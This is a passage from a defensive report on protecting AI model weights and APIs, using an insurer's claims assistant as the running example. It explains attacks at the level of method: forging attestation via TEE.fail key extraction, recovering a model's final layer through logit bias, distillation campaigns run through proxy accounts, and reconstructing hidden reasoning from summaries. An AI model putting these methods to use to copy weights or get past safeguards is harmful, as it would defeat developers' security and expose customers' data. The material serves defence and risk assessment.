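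Attestation shows that a server is running the approved software, but approved software can have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in Apple's service, which makes a program open files outside its own folder. The researcher received $150,000 for reporting it. A program with such a flaw passes attestation because its hash is the expected one, and so would the flawed inference programs described in "Securing the inference server and separating its users". An SGLang server that gives its weights to outsiders without requiring a key would still do so inside a TEE.

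Even when the model is encrypted while it runs, a customer can collect its answers to train another model, because the answers leave the protected area by design. The size and timing of encrypted packets can reveal a conversation's topic, and the application can write prompts to a log. The host can also switch the machine off, block its network or refuse to start it, which is why Nvidia says confidential computing does not protect against denial of service.

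Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief without the key could store encrypted weights for years, waiting for the key to leak or for a better way to break the encryption. They add that an attacker who could forge the signatures on attestation reports would get past the whole process.

An administrator can also attack the protected hardware with software. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software-based attack to defeat the integrity protection of SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. In February 2025 Google reported a weak signature check in AMD processors that let an attacker load malicious microcode, the processor's low-level instructions. The release rule should therefore require recent firmware, and someone has to update that requirement after each new flaw.

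### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which breaks the protection on Intel and AMD processors that use the newer DDR5 memory. The attacker needs physical access to the server to put a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory, according to SecurityWeek. The device records the data that passes through. Earlier estimates had put such equipment at about $170,000, but CyberInsider reports that the researchers built theirs for under $1,000, partly from second-hand components.

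The recorded data is unreadable, but Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the same value at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can see when a value repeats and, by comparing many recordings, can work out a key the processor is using. The researchers extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) quotes their statement that these included secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines.

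An attestation key is more useful to an attacker than the data on one server, because the attacker can use it to sign a report that describes approved software in protected memory while running something else on an ordinary machine. The signature is valid, so the key service releases the weights. The researchers showed that the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, because Nvidia's system relies on evidence from the processor as well as the GPU. They could run AI workloads without protection and still pass the check.

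Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Nvidia's threat model already excluded physical attacks. Only weeks before TEE.fail, other researchers had published Battering RAM and WireTap, two attacks that used similar devices and worked on the older DDR4 memory.

How much this matters depends on who has access to the machine. In a guarded data centre, an attacker needs someone who can open a server and attach equipment without a colleague noticing, which is possible but risky. In the insurer's building, the developer wants to keep out the machine's owner, who can work on the server undisturbed. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, says that the technology should make such an attack uneconomic. With a $1,000 device, however, the attack is cheap compared with a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A developer that installs secret weights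 on a customer's premises should therefore also use locked and monitored cabinets, and choose only customers that would lose a great deal in a lawsuit. It shouldn't install its most dangerous models there at all, because RAND's two highest security levels require protection against physical attacks.

An attacker could also buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use the key to impersonate a protected machine. A service can prevent this by accepting attestation reports only from machines on its own list. Apple introduced its record of Google's hardware to guard against supply-chain tampering, but the record should also help against this attack.

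### What it costs and which chips support it

Protection slows inference only a little on current Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a test of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, on B300 chips. Nvidia ran the model with and without protection at seven levels of traffic, from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

| Length of each request | Loss of throughput | Average over the seven levels |
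|---|---|---|
| 1,024 input and 1,024 output tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% | 4.9% |
| 8,192 input and 1,024 output tokens | 1.0% to 3.6% | 2.8% |

Nvidia's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but throughput fell by more than 2% in 12 of the 14 measurements. The delay comes mainly from encrypting each piece of work that the processor sends to the GPU, so many small pieces cause more delay than a few large ones. Attestation normally happens once, when the server starts, and doesn't slow individual requests. Nvidia sells the chips and tested with a version of SGLang that had two changes to reduce the delay, so a buyer should repeat the test with its own software.

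The insurer could afford even the worst result, a 7.5% loss of throughput. On an installation that costs $1,536 a day, replacing the lost capacity would cost about $125 a day.

The choice of chips is a bigger restriction. According to Nvidia, Rubin is the third generation to have the technology, after Hopper and Blackwell, so older Nvidia chips don't have it. Some modes also limit how many GPUs can work together. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for one version of its software list support for the H200 only as a single GPU per virtual machine, but include a multi-GPU mode for the H100. Nvidia's B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them. A model that needs 16 GPUs has to run on more than one of these systems, so its data crosses a network that needs its own protection. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't cover the security of links between accelerators.

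Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, have only just gained support for confidential computing. AMD announced in November that the TPU 8tx is the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026). TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that important security details remain unpublished and Google's documentation still says customers can't attach TPUs to its confidential virtual machines.

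Developers can work around missing support, but the protection is weaker. In 2025, Anthropic described an experimental design in which a small program in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. The rest of the inference server, which changes often, never receives readable data. But Anthropic would still have to trust its cloud companies to secure the building and the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. Anthropic called the work early research and did not announce a product.

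Confidential inference would add little for the claims assistant's main model, because the cloud company already stores the claim documents. It is more useful for the backup model if the insurer rents chips from a different company. The backup's weights are public, but the confidential mode hides customers' prompts from that company, and it slows the model by a few percent.

### Questions for the seller

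An insurer that is offered "confidential inference" should ask these questions before it signs.

1. Who can't read what? The seller should name the cloud company, the developer or both, and say whether the promise covers the weights, the prompts or both.
2. Where does the encrypted connection end? It should end inside the protected area. The seller should also list the logs, caches and classifiers that handle readable text.
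3. What happens when attestation fails? The insurer's software should refuse to send anything. The seller can demonstrate this by starting a server with one altered file. Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) says that complete baseline adoption ties protection to the verified identity of the application, so a check that the server has the right kind of chip is not enough.
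4. What software does the approved hash stand for? A good answer includes source code or a published program, and the name of someone independent who has examined it.
5. Who can change the rule that releases the key? If one administrator at the hosting company can do it alone, the weights aren't hidden from that company.
6. Which chips will run the model, and how many does it need? The seller should confirm that protection covers every GPU and every link between machines.
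7. Who can touch the servers, and does the service accept reports from any genuine processor or only from listed machines? The answer shows whether the seller has taken TEE.fail into account.
8. How quickly does the seller block an image or firmware version after someone finds a flaw in it? It should give a number of hours or days and an example.
9. What did the auditor examine, and when? NCC Group (2025), which reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, noted limits in its coverage of several components, including attestation and encryption between the front-end services and the model server. The Ernst & Young report in Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the system that provisions Apple's servers, for a period that ended in April 2026, before the move into Google's data centres.

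## Limiting what can be copied through the API

Even when the weight files and the server's memory are secure, someone with an ordinary account can collect a model's answers. With enough answers, they can learn a good deal about the model or train another model to imitate it.

What they end up with differs from what a thief gets by stealing the files (see "Preventing theft of the weight files").

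| Method | What the copier holds | What the copier lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weight files | The model itself, with all its abilities | Chips to run it on, and perhaps the model code |
| Parameter extraction | A few exact facts about the model, such as the weights of its final layer | Nearly all the other weights, so the copier can't run the model |
| Distillation | A different model, with its own weights, that answers much like the original | Abilities that the collected answers didn't show, and usually the original's safeguards |

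Server hosting prevents only direct access to the model files. Parameter extraction and distillation use answers that the provider sends on purpose, so the provider can only limit how much each answer reveals and who can collect answers in bulk.

### Calculating weights from a model's scores

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how outsiders calculated some of the weights of OpenAI's commercial models for a few dollars, with the company's permission. The providers have since changed their APIs, but the attack shows that a harmless-looking API setting can leak weights.

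Before a language model outputs a token, it has reduced the whole prompt to a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its final layer turns that list into one score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden vector

W is a table of weights with a row for each token and a column for each number in the hidden vector. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden vector. One version of Meta's LLaMA has 32,000 tokens and 8,192 hidden dimensions.

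Suppose a toy model knows five words and has two hidden dimensions. The table below gives its W and the scores for three prompts.

| Word | Row of W | Prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt C, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| no | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| claim | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| water | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| paid | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

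The score for "water" on prompt A, for instance, is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. An attacker sees only the scores. Five scores could vary in five independent ways, but in every row the score for C is the score for B minus the score for A. The scores for a fourth prompt would also be a mixture of the scores for A and B, because any pair of numbers is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker concludes that the model has two hidden dimensions.

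The scores for A and B also give the attacker a version of W, with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (4, 7) and (−1, 2). These numbers differ from the real ones, but they preserve the relationships between the words. For example, the row for "claim" is the sum of the rows for "yes" and "no" in both versions. The attacker's version is the real W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table. Mathematicians call this recovering W up to a linear transformation. The attacker can't work out the exact W from the scores, because a model with the altered table and matching changes to its hidden vectors would produce the same scores.

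In a real model, rounding errors hide such exact patterns. Carlini and colleagues therefore collected scores for more prompts than the model had hidden dimensions and used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the data varies in each independent direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with 2,048 hidden dimensions, the variation dropped sharply after the 2,047th direction. Their estimate of the number of hidden dimensions was off by at most one for five of the six open-weight models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

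Commercial APIs didn't return a score for every token, but OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let the caller raise the score of chosen tokens. The researchers used this adjustment, called logit bias, to bring other tokens into the top five a few at a time, and reconstructed the full list of scores from the results.

Carlini and colleagues found the hidden dimension of OpenAI's ada model (1,024) for $1 and extracted its final layer for $4. For babbage, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, they paid $2 and $12. They also found the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these dimensions but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the final layers of these two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it.

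The researchers recovered none of the earlier layers, which perform most of the model's computation. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the final layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the final layer.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can remove logit bias or refuse requests that combine it with probabilities. Hiding the probabilities alone does not stop the attack, because the researchers could still work out the scores from the tokens the model chose, using about 15 times as many requests. A provider could also make the model look larger than it is by adding noise in extra dimensions, which is how the researchers disguised GPT-2 Small as a model with 1,024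 dimensions.

A later theoretical paper, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), studies whether an efficient algorithm could copy entire models of a simpler kind, including the hidden Markov models used in early language software. This is far from copying the weights of a modern commercial model. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed a leak that was more urgent for providers to fix. Outsiders could use the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to recover the hidden reasoning that their models produce before they answer. This reasoning contains no weights, but it is excellent material for distillation.

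### How distillation works

Distillation needs only text. The copier sends a large set of questions to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. The copier then trains its own model (the student) on the questions and answers, adjusting the student's weights to make the teacher's words more likely. The two models can differ in size and design.

The most useful text to collect is the model's reasoning before it answers, also called its chain of thought. A student model trained only on the answer "the claim is payable" learns one conclusion, but the steps that led to it may help with other claims, so providers hide the reasoning or return only a summary.

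Collecting the data is cheap compared with developing a leading model. At the claims assistant's 1.8 cents per request, 16 million requests would cost $288,000. Requests that need long reasoning would cost more, while someone copying the model with stolen API keys would pay less or nothing.

The copier still has to train a good model, and distillation is usually only part of that training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a problem and training makes the correct ones more likely. In almost all the paper's tests on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

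Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct answer only if the student model sometimes produces one. Distillation raises the chance that at least one of many attempts is right, and reinforcement learning then makes the right answer more likely on the first attempt. The researchers tested the combination only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, so the benefit to a leading model could be larger or smaller.

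### The campaigns that providers report

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies in February of making over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services, which create accounts in bulk and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

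In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described larger campaigns. The table gives the company's own counts from both accounts.

| Accused company | When | Exchanges | What it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and control of a computer |
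| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of several tools together |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Improved versions of its own users' coding sessions |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning on software and other long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning, and answers for its own customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, and cleaning up data it had collected |
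| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning, and answers for its own customers |

The February totals average about 670 exchanges per account. The claims assistant makes that many requests in 19 minutes, so a per-account limit low enough to catch such a campaign would also block ordinary businesses. The averages in some later cases are even less conspicuous. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Xiaomi's whole campaign averaged 20,000 exchanges a day, less than half of the insurer's traffic.

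Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi or a DeepSeek model. The requests included live passwords and internal company documents. If this is accurate, those customers' data went to a company they had never dealt with, and at least part of it became training data.

Some companies may get a model's outputs without opening accounts with its provider. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that record their users' conversations. MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on it. Banning the accounts behind these conversations doesn't recover transcripts already sold.

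Other providers report similar activity. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has drawn attention to it since early 2025. Google Cloud reported an increase in extraction attempts in an update to its November 2025 findings. It classes the attempts as intellectual property theft and says Google has detected and disrupted some of them.

NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusations in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They urged American developers to look for coordinated accounts, subtly alter answers to suspected distillers, and share evidence with other model providers and cloud platforms.

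### The dispute over distillation

China has publicly rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers answered an earlier round of accusations in 2025, as Javaheri and colleagues note, but American companies and agencies have since renewed them. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's latest claims in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

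The attributions rest mainly on the providers' own records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic says it linked each February campaign to a company through IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies. Some of the evidence is persuasive. Metadata from the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. But proxy networks make it harder to tell who sent a particular request, and some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

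The government's advisory supports the general accusation, but some of its details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so it can't have been used to train the original R1, though it might have contributed to a later version. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September account mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt that Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks, but readers can't tell whether they do.

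It is even harder to know how much the collected data helped. The agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development, but a company can collect millions of answers and gain little from them. The counts also include requests used to serve customers, grade answers or clean up data. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a real benefit is plausible. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies have everything they need to do that with their own models.

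Anthropic also has an interest in the argument. In its February account, it cites the campaigns in support of export controls on advanced chips, arguing that Chinese companies' fast progress depends partly on American models. The technical findings may still be right, but the political conclusion needs better evidence of how much distillation contributes to that progress.

Developers regularly use distillation to train small, cheap models on the answers of their own large ones, and nobody in the dispute objects to the technique itself. Anthropic complains that the companies copied its model covertly, through fraudulent accounts and without permission. Tom's Hardware points out that critics can make a similar complaint about American developers, who trained on pirated books and articles from the web. It also cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used models including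 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data. Kimi's weights are public, so that case didn't require fake accounts.

The safety argument for limiting copying is stronger because it doesn't depend on who deserves to profit. A student model learns the teacher's abilities but not necessarily when to refuse. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the collected exchanges contain little about either. It also accuses Zhipu of taking cyber skills from American models to develop GLM-5.3. A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

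### What the defences stop and what they cost

Withholding scores works well against parameter extraction but does almost nothing against distillation, which needs only the model's answers. Developers also lose some useful functions when an API removes logit bias and probabilities. For example, an application that must choose between "approved", "rejected" and "pending" can use logit bias to restrict the model to those words, and it can use probabilities to find uncertain answers that a person should check. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which preserves some control over the model's output.

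Identity checks make it more expensive to create thousands of accounts. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for its student, security research and start-up programmes because distillers exploited them most often. It can now ask a suspicious account's owner to prove their identity, and bans those who don't. Honest users have to hand over documents, and some won't have the right ones. The checks can't stop a distiller that uses a real company's stolen key (see "Controlling who can call the model") or buys transcripts.

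To detect copying that keeps the average use per account low, the provider looks for accounts that share payment methods, switch on and off together or send variations of the same prompt. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the government's advisory, including new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum and nonstop use day and night. The last sign also fits the claims assistant, which answers customers at 3 a.m., so a personal subscription with the traffic of a large company is better evidence.

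Detecting distillation requires the provider to analyse customers' traffic and compare it across accounts, which reduces privacy. It is also difficult when a distiller spreads requests over several providers and cloud platforms, because each sees only a small part of the traffic. Sharing evidence helps, but it can also spread one provider's mistaken accusation against a customer to other providers.

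The best measured result comes from combining several defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The company restricted the movement of hidden reasoning between accounts, added a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and subjected persistent offenders to bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. It reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier.

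Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, describes the result as a reduction in "suspected" extraction. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the figures might miss a distiller with a new method. The range is also wide. For a campaign of Alibaba's size, a 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million exchanges, while a 90% reduction would leave 15 million, nearly as many as all three February campaigns together.

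Even an error rate this low could affect many people. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of the claims assistant's requests, 50 would fail each day. The real number should be lower, because the rate is an upper limit and claims questions don't usually ask for the model's reasoning. The Tribune reports that the defences have also led Anthropic to turn away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

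Providers summarise a model's reasoning to deprive distillers of the best training data, but this makes copying less convenient without preventing it. Javaheri and colleagues gave the summaries and final answers to a weak model, which wrote out plausible reasoning in full, and then trained a student model on the result. The reconstructed reasoning didn't have to match the original, only to be about as useful. After reinforcement learning, the student improved about as much as it would have with the original reasoning. They also used the approach to copy reasoning ability from three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. Summaries also give honest developers less information about why a model made a mistake.

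Providers also protect the hidden reasoning more directly. Anthropic says that on several recent Claude models, new API accounts can no longer edit the messages, tools or system prompt that come before the model's reasoning in a conversation. Distillers used such edits to make the model reveal its reasoning. Legitimate applications also make these edits, for example to delete an old document and save tokens. Anthropic still supports these uses, but developers have to adjust their programs.

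A provider can alter its model's answers to make them worse as training data. In antidistillation sampling, the provider changes how its model (the teacher) chooses words, so that a model trained on its answers (the student) performs badly. Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths of this defence, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student did worse at first but almost caught up after reinforcement learning. At the highest strength the damage lasted, but mainly because the teacher had become very bad. No provider could sell a model that had lost 86% of its performance, and the researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much.

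To avoid making answers worse for every customer, a provider can alter them only for customers it suspects of copying the model. The US agencies recommend this, and suggest that providers could send suspects to weaker models without telling them. This is the most worrying defence for honest customers, because they may not notice if they are wrongly suspected. The insurer's assistant, for example, would keep running but might misread more claim letters. The agencies also report that some distillers check the quality of the answers they receive, so a professional copier may notice the change before an insurer does. An error message is fairer to honest customers, although a distiller who receives one will also know to try another account.

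Watermarks could help to prove copying, though they don't prevent it. The provider uses a secret rule to favour some words slightly over others, leaving a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can find in enough text. The same pattern in a student model's answers is evidence that it learned from watermarked text. A copier can weaken the pattern by having another model rephrase the answers or by mixing them with other data. The rule also limits the model's choice of words, which matters little in an email but more in code or a claim number, where often only one choice is right. A watermark would be more useful in the current dispute if an independent laboratory could run the test, because people would no longer have to rely on the provider's private records.

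### What the insurer should do

The claims assistant's traffic can look like a distillation campaign because it sends many requests day and night, all on one narrow subject and starting with the same system prompt. The insurer should tell its provider what traffic to expect, use a verified company account, and ask for a named contact who can reverse a mistaken block. The contract should require notice before the provider sends requests to a weaker model. The insurer can also run its test claims every day so staff notice if the answers suddenly get worse.

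The insurer should buy access only from the developer or a known cloud platform. A cheap reseller may store customers' medical details and sell them as training data, or use a different model from the one it advertises. The insurer's backup copy of Kimi avoids the forwarding that Anthropic describes, because it never sends requests to Moonshot.

Encrypted reasoning in logs may not stay secret. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning that developers had published in public code repositories and recovered 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. Some of the personal information wasn't in the user's visible input. The insurer should delete encrypted reasoning when a conversation ends and remove it from any log it shares with a supplier.

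If the insurer fine-tunes its own model on old claims, a competitor could try to distil that model through the app. The limit of 30 questions a day would slow this down. One account would need almost 14 years to collect 150,000 answers, the size of DeepSeek's campaign as reported in February. A thousand accounts would need five days, but the competitor would have to hold a thousand policies. The app should return only the final answer, without scores or reasoning.

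The insurer may itself want to use distillation, for instance to train a small model for the phone on the hosted model's answers. It should check the provider's terms before collecting those answers, because many providers forbid customers from training certain models on their outputs. An open-weight teacher model whose licence allows this would be safer.

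## Responding when a key, the code or the weights leak

A company that takes every precaution described so far may still leak a key, its code or its weights. Its response should depend first on how much of the loss it can undo. It can revoke a leaked API key within minutes, which makes the thief's copy useless. It can't take back leaked application code, but it can replace any secrets in the code and fix flaws that others might find. Copied weights keep working as long as the thief has chips to run them.

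| What leaked | First hour | First day | Later | Logs that show what the thief took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Revoke it, install a new one and save the logs | Compare the provider's bill with the backend's own count; look for users or keys the thief created | Find out how the key got out; switch to short-lived credentials | The provider's usage records for that key; the cloud account's activity log; the backend's call log |
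| Application code | Withdraw the release and revoke every secret in it | Publish a clean version; fix the flaws that the code reveals; warn users about fake copies | Treat the design and the prompts as public | Download records from the package registry or storage folder; the code repository's access log |
| Weights | Block outbound traffic and disable the identity the thief used | Work out which files left and whether the thief can decrypt and run them; tell hosting partners and the authorities | Ask websites to remove copies; prepare for misuse of the model | The model registry's read log; records of outbound traffic; the key service's log of released keys |

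When a key leaks, the investigation has to cover the whole period since the key became visible, even if that was months before anyone noticed. Many services delete old logs automatically, so someone should save them in the first hour. Staff also need to check whether the thief used the key to create another one, because revoking the first key may leave the second working.

If application code leaks, staff should search the exact files that outsiders received for secrets, since a build program can add secrets that aren't in the source code. Takedown requests are worth sending but won't achieve much, because copies can spread within hours, as they did after the Claude Code leak (see "What an AI product consists of and where each part runs").

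### When someone has copied the weights

Speed matters most while the thief is still copying the weights. If 1 TB of weights is leaving at 1,000 GB a day and the developer cuts the connection after six hours, the thief has 250 GB, a quarter of the files, which isn't enough to run the model. But a thief who first compressed the files to a sixteenth of their size would have finished in an hour and a half, so the alarm has to go off early. Staff should disconnect the machine but leave it on, because its memory may contain the thief's tools, which would be lost if it were switched off.

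Next, the developer needs to find out whether the thief can use the stolen files. If the files were encrypted and staff can account for every key the key service released, the developer can encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy the old one. The thief then can't read the stolen files unless someone later breaks the encryption. If the thief copied the weights from a running server's memory, they were already decrypted, and the developer should assume the thief has a usable copy of the model.

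Traffic records show how much data left but usually not what it was, so an unexplained transfer of 60 GB could be a compressed copy of the model. The records need to be out of the intruder's reach, on a system that the server's administrators can't change. They should go back at least a year, because some intrusions stay undiscovered for that long.

The developer can't update a stolen copy of the weights, but it can limit the damage. Attackers can practise jailbreaks on the copy in private, so the hosted version needs stronger classifiers. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use it to search widely used programs and report any flaws to the programs' makers before the thief exploits them.

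### What became of LLaMA and Miqu

The two best-known weight leaks both began with copies that the developers had shared with selected recipients, not with a break-in at the developer. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the files as a torrent on the message board 4chan. People downloading a torrent get pieces of the files from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

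Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to bypass its approval process but defended its release policy. It also sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them. The copies kept circulating, and within weeks programmers were running versions on ordinary laptops. In July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses.

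In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the connection on X. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older model, which Mistral had trained from Llama 2. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider attribution, but did not demand its removal. Other users converted the files to a format easier to modify and combined them with other models.

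Neither company got its copies back. Both could respond mildly because their models were nearly outdated and a better one was on the way. A developer whose most dangerous model leaked couldn't respond so mildly. One useful precaution, suggested by the Miqu case, is to give each customer's copy a different watermark, so the developer can tell whose copy leaked and cut off that customer.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft or leak of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest reported case is the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic says nobody accessed the weights. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none happened, because a victim may not notice a theft and often has no duty to report one.

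### Two incidents at the insurer

Suppose an engineer at the insurer creates a permanent API key for the claims assistant and accidentally uploads it to a public repository. A scanning tool finds it three days later. The person on call revokes the key immediately. If installing a new one takes ten minutes, about 350 requests arrive in the meantime, and the gateway can send them to the backup model, which has its own credential. The engineer should remove the key from the repository and its history only after that.

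The backend logged 150,000 requests over the three days, but the provider billed for 190,000. At the usual 1.8 cents each, the extra 40,000 cost about $720. The daily spending cap of $1,350 would not have stopped the thief, who added only $240 a day to the normal $900.

The insurer can do all of this itself, but it needs the provider's records to learn which addresses used the key and whether anyone read files or conversations stored in the account. If the key could open such files and the provider has no record of who read them, the insurer should assume the thief read them. The provider also decides whether to refund the charges.

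In the second case, the model provider reports that an intruder had access to its systems for ten days. The insurer can switch to its backup model, replace any credentials the provider holds, and estimate how many customers the breach affects. If the provider stores prompts for 30 days, an intruder who reached that storage on the first day could also read the previous month's prompts. The breach could then expose 40 days of prompts, or two million requests. The insurer can identify the customers who sent them from its call log, which doesn't contain the text of the prompts.

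An intruder on the inference servers could also have altered answers. Staff should check the tool requests from those ten days for unusual searches or emails, and rerun the test claims before returning to the main model.

Only the provider can find out which prompts the intruder read, whether the intruder took the weights and when its systems are safe again, so the insurer should ask for these answers in writing. Its contract should set a deadline for the first notice and require updates, because OpenAI waited 16 days for the affected data after the Mixpanel breach. If the intruder took the weights, the insurer loses nothing directly, but the insurer's limits on the email tool become more important because attackers can practise attacks on a private copy of the model.

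### OpenAI's 2023 breach and the case for mandatory reporting

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. According to a July 2024 New York Times report, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer or partner information, and believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

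That belief may have been right, but OpenAI was assessing its own breach with limited evidence. An intelligence agency might have recognised the intruder's methods from other attacks, and other developers could have checked their systems for the same person. The chance of getting such help is the main argument for mandatory reporting. The main arguments against it are that early reports are often wrong and that a government's collection of them would be a valuable target for spies. California and New York partly answer these objections by letting developers amend their reports and exempting them from public-records requests.

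### Reporting duties in December 2026

| Rules | Who is covered | When access to or theft of weights counts | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, security chapter | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act | When it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after the developer becomes aware | In use; signing is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | When it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | In force since January 2026 |
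| New York's RAISE Act | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | When it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that it happened | In force from 1 January 2027 |

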